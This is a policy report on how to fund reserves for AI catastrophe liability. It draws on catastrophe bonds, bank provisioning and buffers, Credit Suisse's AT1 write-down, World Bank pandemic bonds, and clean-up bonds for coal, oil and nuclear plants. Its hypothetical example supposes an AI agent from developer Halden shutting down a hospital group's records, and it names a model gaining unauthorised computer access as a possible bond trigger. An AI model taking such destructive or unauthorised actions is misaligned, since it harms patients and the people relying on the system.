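The bonds have an important advantage over shared liability because the cash is already in a separate company, so it is available even if every AI developer is in trouble. However, investors could lose money twice, since an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of any AI shares they owned. Hurricane bonds are popular partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would add to their costs, so they would probably want more interest.

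Defining the event that triggers payment is harder still. Tying payment to court awards would match the victims' losses well but could take years. A bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to computers without permission. That would be faster but might pay for the wrong accidents. The Hugging Face break-in would have triggered payment although the known damage was limited. Halden's hospital accident might not have, if the hospitals had given the agent access to their records. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says such bonds don't yet exist because there is no accepted trigger.

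AI Frontiers suggests combining the two methods. A measurable event would move the cash into escrow, and a court would later decide who receives it. This protects the money, which matters if the developer is about to fail, but it doesn't pay the victims any sooner. Another option is to pay out once total losses from AI across the industry pass a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

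A bond shifts the loss from the developer to investors, so it could make the developer less careful. To prevent this, AI Frontiers proposes tying the interest rate to an independent safety score. The effect would be small at first. Cutting the interest on a $100 million bond to zero would save the developer at most $14 million a year, which would not pay for $60 million of monitoring. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds, it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand the trigger.

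### The government as the last insurer

None of these schemes could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Weil suggests copying the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the American government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorism. That Act limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, but Congress could set a different limit for AI.

There is a good case for agreeing on a public scheme before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes a public scheme as politically difficult for now, because no AI disaster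 has yet forced governments and insurers to act.

Trout's other proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have developers above a computing threshold pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would promise to cover disasters that private insurers can't. The fee would depend on the expected damage. If a training run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million, and at one in 1,000 it would be $1 billion.

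Nobody can measure such probabilities directly, so the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to answer "1 in 1,000" and 25% did, everyone who gave that answer would earn more. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

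Developers would still be tempted to give low estimates to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. He acknowledges that respondents could collude and that the method needs more testing. Even if all the experts answered honestly, they could still be wrong by a factor of ten, because the method can't supply knowledge they don't have.

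Trout criticises the fees the government has charged nuclear plants for similar protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Owners could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. His own fee could have the same fault if it depended only on computing power, so the survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards.

The fees would not build up a reserve either, because Trout recommends spending the money on public programmes, including safety research. Developers would help choose the research by contributing to projects, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. The research might prevent some disasters, but victims of any that still happened would depend on taxpayers. If the government saved the fees instead, the reserve would grow slowly. With a fee of $100 million on each of ten training runs a year, it would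 hold $5 billion after five years, a tenth of the damage from Halden's accident.

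## Have automatic reserves in banking and catastrophe finance worked when needed?

In real crises, banks and aid organisations have relied on arrangements similar to a conditional reserve. Regulators, banks and the World Bank set rules in advance for when a bank had to save or when investors would lose their money, hoping to depend less on judgement during a crisis.

### Spain made banks save during a boom

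Banks tend to make their worst loans during a boom. Almost everyone is repaying on time then, so a bank that counts only loans already in trouble reports its best profits just before a crash. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks record losses on healthy loans too, a system called *dynamic provisioning*. The charge reduced a bank's reported profit, so the bank had less to pay shareholders, but it didn't hand any cash to a trustee.

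Under the version in force from 2005, a bank calculated the year's charge for each class of loan like this:

charge = α × (growth in loans) + β × (total loans) − (specific provisions)

*Specific provisions* are the losses a bank records on loans that have already gone bad. The rate α is an estimate of the losses hidden in new loans, and β is the average yearly rate of specific provisions over a full cycle of boom and recession. The charge is positive in years when few loans go bad, so the bank adds to its fund, and negative when many do, so the bank uses the fund to cover some of its losses.

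For loans to small companies, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical bank that lends only to such companies.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Total loans at the end of the year | €100 billion | €95 billion |
| Growth in loans | €10 billion | −€5 billion |
| α × growth | €180 million | −€90 million |
| β × total loans | €650 million | €618 million |
| Specific provisions | €200 million | €2,500 million |
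| Charge | €630 million | −€1,972 million |

The Bank of Spain capped the fund at 125% of α times total loans, so this bank could save at most €2.25 billion. One bad year would use up nearly all of it. The cap limits how much profit a bank can hide in the fund.

The fund also had a minimum level, which limited how much banks could draw during the crisis. At first a bank had to keep at least 33% of α times total loans in the fund, so the bank in the example could have drawn only about €1.7 billion in its bad year. In late 2008 the Bank of Spain lowered the minimum to 10% so that banks could use more of their reserves.

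The fund seems to have helped the wider economy. Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, compared banks that the rule had affected to different degrees. They found that one extra percentage point of capital buffer increased lending to companies by 9 percentage points, employment at those companies by 6 points, and their chance of survival by 1 point.

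Comparing banks within Spain is more convincing than comparing Spain with countries that had no such rule, because all the banks went through the same recession. But two of the study's four economists worked at the Bank of Spain, which ran the scheme. The study also found regulatory arbitrage by banks that the rule affected less or did not cover. An AI reserve could have the same effect if customers moved to developers it did not cover.

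However, the fund was far too small for Spain's losses. It held about €25 billion at its peak. In 2012 the government required banks to add more than €80 billion in provisions and capital, mostly because of property loans. It also borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area to rescue the weakest banks. By the end of 2013, more than 13% of bank loans to Spanish companies and households were in trouble. The Bank of Spain had based its rates on earlier downturns, none of which had involved a housing crash this large.

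### One loan crossing a line

In most other countries in 2008, banks recorded a loss only once they had evidence that a loan had gone bad. Critics said this made losses appear too late. Since 2018, an international accounting standard, IFRS 9, has required banks to record some expected loss on every loan from the start. At first, a bank counts only the expected loss from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months (*stage 1*). If the risk of default rises significantly, it must count the expected loss from defaults at any time during the rest of the loan (*stage 2*).

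Suppose a hotel owes a bank £1 million, due in full after five years. The bank estimates a 1% chance of default each year and expects to lose 40% of the loan if the hotel defaults. In stage 1, the bank records an expected loss of £4,000.

Bookings then fall, and the bank raises its estimate to 3% a year. If it still counted only the next 12 months, the expected loss would be £12,000. But if the bank decides that the rise is significant, it has to count all five years. The chance that the hotel defaults at some point is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1%, so the expected loss is about £56,500 (before discounting future losses to today's value). The higher risk adds £8,000, and counting all five years adds another £44,500.

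The standard gives no number for a "significant" rise. It presumes that one has occurred once a payment is 30 days late, but the bank can argue otherwise.

In spring 2020, large numbers of borrowers stopped paying at once, often under payment holidays that governments had encouraged. If banks had applied IFRS 9 mechanically, they could have had to move many of these loans to stage 2 within weeks. They would then have reported very large losses and might have cut lending when companies most needed it.

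The board that writes the standard said that a payment holiday should not automatically move a loan to stage 2, and European regulators agreed. The European Central Bank also encouraged banks to rely on long-term forecasts instead of the worst few months. Banks made many manual adjustments, called *overlays*, to their models' results. The European Banking Authority later worried that some banks were adding overlays to their total loss estimates without raising the estimated default risk of particular loans, so those loans could stay in stage 1.

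Even with this flexibility, banks recorded large losses early. HSBC charged $8.8 billion for expected credit losses in 2020, about three times as much as in 2019. In 2021 it reversed $0.9 billion because fewer borrowers defaulted than it had expected. The regulators' leniency looks sensible in hindsight, but governments were paying many workers' wages and guaranteeing companies' loans. Without that support, the same leniency could have hidden serious losses.

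A regulator that sorts AI models into classes should expect similar requests for leniency. A model is most likely to move into a higher class just after it does something alarming, when its developer may be losing customers and be least able to raise the extra reserve.

### A buffer that regulators can switch off

The *countercyclical capital buffer* is a looser, international version of Spain's idea, and is the kind of bank rule that Mehta adapts for AI. A regulator makes banks hold extra capital while borrowing is growing quickly. In a crisis, the regulator drops the requirement so that banks can absorb losses without cutting lending.

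The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, suggests setting the buffer by the *credit-to-GDP gap*. This is the difference between private debt as a percentage of national income and its long-run trend. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the guide is:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The buffer is zero for small gaps and 2.5% for large ones. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €1.25 billion of extra capital.

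Regulators can depart from the guide, and Britain was fortunate that the Bank of England did. In 2018 the guide implied a buffer of zero, because British debt had fallen so far from its peak before the 2008 crisis that the gap was well below zero. The Bank set the buffer at 1% anyway, which left it room to cut the buffer to zero on 11 March 2020. It said the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending.

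The guide also worked badly once the pandemic began. National income fell sharply during the lockdowns, so debt rose as a share of income, and in many countries the formula moved towards a higher buffer when banks needed a lower one.

Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. The United States, Spain and Italy had never set one above zero, so they had nothing to release.

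It is hard to know how much lending the cuts produced, because governments were guaranteeing loans at the same time. Economists at the European Central Bank found that banks with little capital above their requirements lent less during the pandemic than banks with more, even though regulators had told banks they could use their remaining buffers. Banks that do so face limits on dividends, and investors may take it as a sign of weakness. Formally dropping a requirement therefore seems to help more than telling banks they may fall below it.

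### Credit Suisse's bonds

Since the 2008 crisis, banks have also sold bonds that can absorb losses. An *Additional Tier 1* bond, or AT1, pays a high rate of interest, but if the bank gets into serious trouble, the bond either turns into shares or becomes worthless. The usual trigger is the bank's core capital falling below a set share of its risk-weighted assets.

Many of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds were set to absorb losses if the bank's capital ratio fell below 7%. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022. But customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the Swiss authorities did not expect the bank to survive on its own beyond the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023.

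On the Sunday, the authorities arranged for Credit Suisse's rival UBS to take it over. The rescue included a government guarantee of CHF 9 billion against losses and up to CHF 100 billion of emergency cash, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lost anything, received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion.

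The capital ratio had not fallen below the trigger, so FINMA (2023) relied on another clause in the contracts. Under that clause, the bonds became worthless in a "viability event", which included extraordinary government support. FINMA also relied on an emergency order that the government had amended that same day.

About 3,000 bondholders appealed. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a lead case (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the government had helped it pay departing customers rather than rebuild its capital. The court also found no adequate legal basis for taking the bondholders' property and considered the emergency provision unconstitutional.

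CDBF's legal commentary *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) reports that, on the afternoon of the rescue, Credit Suisse itself said in an email that the terms of the bonds did not allow a write-down, which is awkward for FINMA.

But the commentary criticizes the court. It argues that customers were leaving because they feared further losses, so the bank's capital satisfied its regulator but no longer convinced anyone else. The guarantee and the cancelled bonds together gave UBS a cushion of about CHF 25 billion. Without the cancellation, either the government would have had to guarantee more or the merger might have failed.

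This explains well why the authorities wanted the money, but it doesn't settle what investors had agreed to. Arbitrators have disagreed about that too. Credit Suisse had paid some senior staff partly in certificates modelled on the AT1 bonds, and UBS cancelled the certificates as well. According to Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors’ Back-Pay Claims*, one arbitrator rejected claims by two former managing directors, reasoning that "capital adequacy" is a broad term that includes a bank's ability to keep functioning. Another arbitrator reached the opposite conclusion and awarded a different banker nearly $1 million.

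FINMA and UBS have appealed the court's ruling. The Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling until it decides the appeal, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). That month the Supreme Court published a judgment upholding the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses because existing banking law justified it. The judgment may encourage FINMA, though taking investors' property is a different matter from stopping bonuses.

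Bondholders have had less success abroad. In July 2026 an American appeals court dismissed a suit seeking about $370 million because Switzerland has sovereign immunity, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*.

Even if the bondholders win in Switzerland, they may recover less than CHF 16.5 billion. The Administrative Court has not decided whether to reverse the cancellation, and CDBF doubts that anyone can restore the bonds. The investors might have to claim damages from FINMA or the Swiss state instead. The bonds traded at around 30% of face value before that weekend, so damages might be closer to CHF 5 billion. A court could also decide that the bonds would have been worthless without the merger.

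The bonds absorbed losses when the authorities needed them to, but more than three years later it is still uncertain whether that was lawful. A catastrophe bond for AI could lead to a similar dispute if its trigger were a phrase such as "serious loss of control". British and European law avoids part of the problem by giving the authorities a direct power to write down AT1 bonds, according to Slaughter and May's *AT1 write-down and conversion triggers*. An AI law could state who may declare that a trigger has occurred and which facts they must establish, instead of leaving this to each bond's contract.

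### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The closest precedent for AI catastrophe bonds comes from public health. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, other countries were slow to provide money, and the delay was expensive. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) quotes World Health Organization estimates that an effective response would cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

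The World Bank responded with a fund in two parts. Donor governments financed a *cash window*, from which a committee could approve payments. The larger *insurance window* would automatically pay the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. To fund it, investors bought $320 million of bonds in July 2017, and insurers promised another $105 million through *swaps*, contracts with a similar effect. Donors paid the premiums.

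For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the main conditions. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The outbreak had to have killed at least 250 people in countries eligible for the Bank's support, with 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries. Cases also had to be growing exponentially, which an independent company checked using two weeks of data.

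Similar conditions had already prevented a payment during a major outbreak. By July 2019 Ebola had killed about 1,700 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, far more than the 250 deaths required. But it had not killed 20 people in a second country, so the insurance window did not pay the $45 million that would otherwise have been due. The cash window had no such condition and paid $50 million towards fighting the outbreak.

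COVID-19 eventually triggered the bonds. The table combines dates from the fact sheet and from the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020) and *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China informed the World Health Organization of the outbreak |
| 31 March 2020 | The outbreak first met the growth condition; the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases |
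| 16 April | The independent company confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition |
| 24 April | $63.3 million arrived from the swaps; the poorest countries had reported 35,195 cases |
| 27 April | The committee divided the money among 64 countries |
| 15 May | $132.5 million arrived from the bonds |
| 30 September | The last of the money had reached the countries by this date |

The 12-week wait and the two weeks of data would have prevented any payment before 9 April even if cases had grown fast enough from the start. By the time the first money arrived, the poorest countries had more than seven times as many reported cases as on 31 March.

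The payment was also much smaller than the advertised cover of $425 million. The bonds and swaps came in two classes. The riskier class, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses in full. The other class, worth $275 million, mainly covered influenza, and only 16.67% of it ($45.8 million) was available for a coronavirus. The insurance paid the maximum possible for COVID-19, $195.8 million. The 64 countries that shared it received about $3 million each on average. The World Bank Group promised up to $160 billion of other support, about 800 times the insurance payment.

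Critics had called the bonds a good deal for investors and a poor one for global health. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.8 million, so their money went further than it would have as a simple grant. That doesn't show the price was fair, since it took the worst pandemic in a century to trigger the payment. The insurance expired in July 2020, and the World Bank did not renew it.

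The conditions were strict partly for financial reasons. Tacheva and colleagues cite an analysis by Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, which argues that such bonds attract investors only if payouts are unlikely. Bonds that paid out early in an outbreak would also pay out for some outbreaks that soon fade, so investors would demand more interest. For the same reason, an AI bond that paid out after any unauthorised intrusion would cost more than one that paid out only after proven damage.

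### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A regulator could copy the first part of Spain's formula for AI fairly easily. If Halden's yearly revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, a 10% charge on the growth would add $400 million to its reserve. Setting β would be harder because the Bank of Spain could estimate it from past loan losses, and AI has no such record. If β were 1% of revenue, Halden would add another $60 million a year, and at 5% it would add $300 million. Nobody has the data to choose between these rates. Spain's fund was too small even with good data, so an AI regulator should be very cautious about claiming that a formula covers the likely losses.

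A bank also makes thousands of loans, and its losses usually build up over months or years, whereas a single AI accident could produce most of a developer's losses in a week. Rapid growth in lending gives regulators some warning of a banking crisis, but nobody has shown that rapid growth in AI revenue predicts accidents. Banks typically get up to a year to meet a higher countercyclical buffer, and Halden would release three new models in that time.

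The two kinds of reserve also have different purposes. When a regulator releases a bank's buffer, the bank keeps the money so that it can go on lending. If an AI regulator did this after an accident, Halden would keep money that its victims needed. The regulator could face strong pressure to do so if Halden was close to bankruptcy and hospitals and government departments relied on its models. The law should therefore bar the trustee from returning any money to the developer while claims are outstanding, even in an emergency. A government that wants to rescue the developer can use its own money, as governments have long done for banks.

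These cases don't support removing officials' judgement. The Bank of England's early buffer and the pandemic fund's cash window both worked better than the formulas used alongside them. FINMA's decision led to years of litigation, probably because it took property from investors. Lowering a capital requirement or giving a grant to fight Ebola rarely leads to lawsuits. An AI law could therefore give officials more freedom to pay victims early than to take money from bondholders or other developers.

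Early payments could be fairly modest. When Halden's agent shut down the hospital group's records in August, the trust held $150 million. The law could let the regulator release up to 10% of that within a week, before anyone had proved a claim. The hospitals could use the $15 million to hire technicians and keep treating patients with paper records, and the trustee would subtract it from their final compensation. If the regulator was wrong about the cause, the hospitals would have to repay the money. The trustee could wait to pay the other $75 million of claims until they were proved.

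## Did clean-up bonds in mining, oil and nuclear power pay when companies failed?

American companies that mine coal, drill for oil on public land or run nuclear reactors must show that they can pay for the clean-up when they finish. Many coal and oil companies have gone bankrupt, so these industries are a good test of whether set-aside money is still there after a company fails. The test is easier than AI would be, because a mine will certainly need filling in and an engineer can estimate the cost before digging starts. Nobody knows whether a particular AI model will cause a catastrophe, or how much one would cost. An arrangement that fails to protect money for a predictable clean-up is unlikely to do better for AI accidents.

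### How a coal mine's bond works

A coal company needs a permit, a plan for restoring the land (called *reclamation*) and a bond before it starts digging. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, the bond must be large enough for the regulator to carry out the plan if the company doesn't. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what that would cost and adjusts the bond when the estimate changes. According to GAO, Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million in 2017 because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

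The company gets its bond back in stages. The Act lets the regulator release 60% once the company has refilled and regraded the land. The regulator must hold the last of the money until new plants have grown successfully for five years, or ten in dry areas. Costanza and Cornwell wanted similar partial refunds for new technology, but such refunds are much simpler for a mine, because an inspector can see whether the company has filled the hole.

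From July 2007 to June 2016, coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds and other assurances. The money covered the required clean-up in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the other 26%, regulators did not yet know. Among the cases with a known result, about 70% of the bonds were big enough, which is a respectable record, but the rest fell short even though engineers had estimated the cost in advance.

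Officials told GAO that a bond could fall short if the company departed from its mining plan or if the mine unexpectedly polluted water. Unexpected water pollution is the part of a mine's clean-up that most resembles an AI accident. It may need treatment for many years, and regulators struggle to get more money for it once mining is under way.

In 2014, Utah recalculated the cost of restoring one mine and asked the company for another $195,000 on top of its existing $445,000 bond. But the company had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013, and it never provided the extra money. Utah collected the original bond in 2017 and expected it to be enough to restore the mine after all. An AI regulator that raised a developer's required reserve after an accident could also be too late to get the extra money.

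### When regulators accepted the companies' own promises

The Act also lets states accept a self-bond instead of outside security. The company must have a history of solvency and either a credit rating of "A" or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country.

That limit requires $4 of tangible net worth for every $1 promised, but net worth can disappear quickly when the price of a company's main product falls. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, all filed for bankruptcy. WORC, a campaign group in the western states, reports in *Now is the time to end self bonding* that they had $2.3 billion of self-bonds between them. If regulators had applied the limit correctly,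 the companies would have needed at least $9.2 billion of tangible net worth to make those promises.

The federal mining regulator reacted only after the bankruptcies. In May 2016 its director, Joe Pizarchik, recommended that states accept no new self-bonds (Insurance Journal, 2016), and the agency issued formal advice in August.

Existing self-bonds were harder to deal with. A state could order a company that no longer passed the test to buy a bond from a surety, but few sureties want a customer that is running out of money. Closing the mines instead would cut off the income meant to pay for the clean-up. Regulators told GAO that it was hard to replace self-bonds when a company stopped qualifying, and hard even to tell whether it still qualified.

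The public seems to have avoided most of the clean-up costs. The companies restructured their debts instead of closing their mines. By 2017 regulators across the country held only about $1.2 billion of self-bonds from all coal companies, so at least $1.1 billion of the three companies' self-bonds was no longer outstanding. Outside bonds had probably replaced most of it. This was possible because lenders still thought the mines were worth running. Lenders might not think an AI developer was worth keeping in business if its main model had just caused a disaster.

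In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonds for coal mining. It had compared coal with metal mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power. Among these, federal rules allowed self-bonds only for coal. The Department of the Interior neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

Any large AI developer that owned a data centre would pass the $20 million asset test, and would probably have passed it before building its first dangerous model. A tougher test would only delay the problem, because a regulator can only examine a company's finances before an accident.

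Surety bonds did better, and by 2017 they made up about 76% of the $10.2 billion that coal regulators held. But officials sometimes struggled to judge whether a surety was financially sound.

### Bonds of $671 for wells that cost $71,000

Taxpayers can be left with most of an oil company's clean-up bill if its bond is too small, even when the surety behind the bond is sound. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases public land for drilling, used to let a company cover all its wells nationwide with a single bond of at least $150,000. In 2024 BLM reported that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 per well, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Plugging a well and restoring the land costs $71,000 on average and sometimes $200,000, according to BLM figures in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*. A company that abandoned an average well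 would therefore forfeit less than 1% of the money it saved by not cleaning up.

The minimum amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. In April 2024 BLM raised two of them sharply and abolished the nationwide bond. In June 2026 it proposed to undo the increases.

| Minimum bond | Before 2024 | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
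| All of a company's leases in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| All of a company's leases in the country | $150,000 | Abolished | BLM asked whether to restore it |

Even the 2024 minimum bonds were low. A company with 100 wells in one state would face an average clean-up bill of $7.1 million, or $71,000 per well. For that company, the minimum bond rose from $250 to $5,000 per well, about 7% of the cost.

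The higher statewide minimum may never take full effect. BLM extended the compliance deadline by a year, to 22 June 2027, while it considered further deregulation. BLM's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposes restoring the old amounts and was open for comments until 24 August.

BLM's main reason is that small companies could not afford the higher bonds and sureties had not provided enough of them. Instead, it would review each company's bond every five years and raise it case by case, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. Individual reviews could in principle match bonds to risk better than a single minimum. But a company can go bankrupt between reviews, and by the time a reviewer notices the danger, it may be unable to pay, as happened in Utah. A surety's refusal to issue a bond may also mean the company is unlikely to plug its wells.

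The same reversal is under way offshore. In 2024 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) required offshore companies to provide about $6.9 billion in bonds for removing old wells and platforms. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* reports that more than 2,700 wells in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for clean-up. In March 2026 BOEM proposed a replacement rule, open for comment until 15 May, that would reduce the required bonds by an estimated $6.2 billion, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

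The Department of the Interior expects the change to save companies about $484 million a year. That is nearly 8% of the $6.2 billion, well above the 1% to 5% that Costanza and Cornwell gave as the usual fee for a surety bond. Some of the saving may come from less paperwork rather than lower fees, but it seems that a guarantee for a risky company can cost about as much as setting aside the company's own cash.

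Offshore companies have a better argument against bonds than cost. When a large oil company sells an old platform, it remains liable for the clean-up if the buyer can't pay. In a letter to BOEM published by the trade association IPAA (2026), a coalition of companies points out that the sellers could have accepted a lower price in exchange for security from the buyers, but many preferred more cash. On this view, making the buyers post bonds now gives the sellers protection that they chose not to pay for.

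The coalition is right about fairness between buyers and sellers. But an earlier owner helps taxpayers only if it is still solvent, and an AI model usually has no earlier owner.

The offshore rules have changed direction repeatedly for nearly a decade, according to Bracewell (2026), another law firm. A reserve for AI developers would be vulnerable to similar reversals, especially if an agency set the amounts and phased them in slowly. Developers would then have several years to persuade the next government to cancel the increase before they had paid it. Legislators could make that harder by writing a minimum into the law and linking it to inflation.

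### What happened when Texas made drillers buy cover

A 2001 Texas law provides some of the best evidence that requiring money in advance makes companies more careful. It required oil and gas companies to obtain outside cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. The judgment-proof theory predicts that such a law would mainly change the behaviour of small drillers, which had the least to lose in bankruptcy.

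Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this prediction with the state's records. He compared how small and large companies responded to the law. He could also use the timing of licence renewals, because drillers renew in different months and the law therefore reached some companies earlier than others. A rise in exits just as companies' own renewals came due would point to the law rather than to a change in the oil price, which would affect every company at once. In the online appendix, he tests the exit results in several ways.

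The small companies' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. If so, bankruptcy had in effect been subsidizing wells that were not worth drilling.

The Texas result is more encouraging than Shavell's model of a minimum asset requirement, in which the rule makes nobody more careful. The difference may be that insurers priced the risk in Texas. They set premiums according to a driller's ability to pay for damage and its safety history, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A careful driller could therefore pay less than a careless one of the same size, whereas a flat reserve would be the same for both.

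The study is most relevant to small AI companies that are about to sell a dangerous model. It is less relevant to the largest developers, which are more like the big oil companies that already had a great deal to lose. Production moved to larger firms, which gives some support to critics who say that such rules favour incumbents. Those larger firms were safer in Texas, but the largest AI companies also build the most dangerous models, so a similar shift in AI might not reduce the risk.

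The law did not end abandoned wells in Texas either. After demand for oil collapsed in the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy there in one year, and many wells had no owner left to plug them, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Texas bases a company's bond on its number of wells, which is easy to check but only loosely related to the cost of plugging them. A bond can therefore drive out some careless companies and still be far too small to pay for cleaning up after those that fail.

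### Trust funds for old reactors

Nuclear power comes closest to a true conditional reserve. The owner of a reactor must show that it will have enough money to dismantle the plant safely, and most build up a trust fund over several decades. Federal regulations set the minimum by a formula. For a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, with a thermal capacity of P megawatts (between 1,200 and 3,400), it is:

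minimum in 1986 dollars = $75 million + $8,800 × P

The owner then multiplies the result by this factor to bring it up to date:

0.65 × L + 0.13 × E + 0.22 × B

L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, as multiples of their 1986 levels. The base amount for a 3,000-megawatt reactor is $101.4 million. If labour costs have since risen to 2.5 times their 1986 level, energy costs to twice and burial costs to ten times, the factor is about 4.1 and the fund must reach roughly $414 million. Burial would then account for more than half of the total, up from less than a quarter of the original estimate.

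The formula is simple and hard to manipulate, because an owner can't argue about its own reactor's costs. But GAO has pointed out that it still rests on information collected more than 30 years ago. Updating prices does not help if the work differs from what engineers expected in the 1980s.

The strongest part of the system is how the money is held. According to the NRC's *Decommissioning Funding Assurance* (2009), the fund is separate from the owner's other assets and the law protects it for the clean-up. The owner cannot use it to pay lenders or shareholders. At first the NRC examined trust agreements mainly when an owner sold a plant. In 1999 it decided that every trust agreement should be in a form it found acceptable, and it made this a rule in 2002 (background in NRC, 2002).

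The rules also bar the trust's manager from investing in the plant's owner or in any other company that runs a reactor, though they allow broad index funds. Without this restriction, a serious accident at one plant could reduce the value of every reactor owner's clean-up fund.

Funds set aside to dismantle nuclear plants can still lose money in an ordinary market crash. Over about two years, they lost $4.4 billion in the stock market while the estimated cost of dismantling the plants rose by more than $4.6 billion, according to AP's *NRC looks at nuke plant shutdown fund shortfalls*. The NRC found that 27 of 104 plants lacked adequate funding at the end of 2008. An NRC economist told AP that the agency had never seen a shortfall like it.

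The NRC asked the owners of all 27 plants for plans to correct the problem and had received every plan by 4 September 2009. An owner could pay in more money, provide a guarantee from a surety or its parent company, or make up the shortfall over time. "We do have some time to recover that shortfall," Adrian Heymer of the industry's trade association said in CorpWatch's *NRC Cites Utility Shortfalls*. About half of the country's reactors already had permission to run for another 20 years.

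Extending a reactor's licence can close a large gap in its dismantling fund without new money. Suppose a fund holds $300 million, dismantling would cost $400 million at today's prices, and the fund grows 2% a year faster than costs. With five years left on the licence, the fund would reach only $331 million in today's prices. With 25 years left, it would reach $492 million. The NRC said it did not count hoped-for stock market gains or extensions it had not yet granted, which is a sensible limit on this method. The recovery in share prices after 2009 presumably also did a lot to close funding gaps.

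Reactor owners can wait for their clean-up funds to grow because they know roughly when they will have to pay and can postpone the work. A fund for AI accidents could face its largest claim the week after a market crash, so it would have to be fully funded at all times.

### Where should an AI reserve be kept?

Suppose Halden must have $2 billion available for accident victims. An accident then causes exactly $2 billion of damage and bankrupts the company. For simplicity, assume that anyone with an ordinary claim on Halden recovers 10 cents on the dollar, however the reserve was arranged.

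| Where the $2 billion was | What is left of it | Victims receive in total |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's own promise | Nothing separate | $200 million |
| A captive insurer that had lent $1.5 billion back to Halden | $500 million in cash and $150 million from the loan | About $785 million |
| A surety bond | All of it, if the surety is solvent | $2 billion |
| An outside trust that bought AI shares, which fall by 60% | $800 million | About $920 million |
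| An outside trust that bought short-term government bonds | All of it | $2 billion |

Halden's own promise is a self-bond, and it fails for the same reason that coal companies' self-bonds nearly did. Unless the rule forbids a captive insurer from lending to its parent, Halden could borrow much of its captive's money to buy chips.

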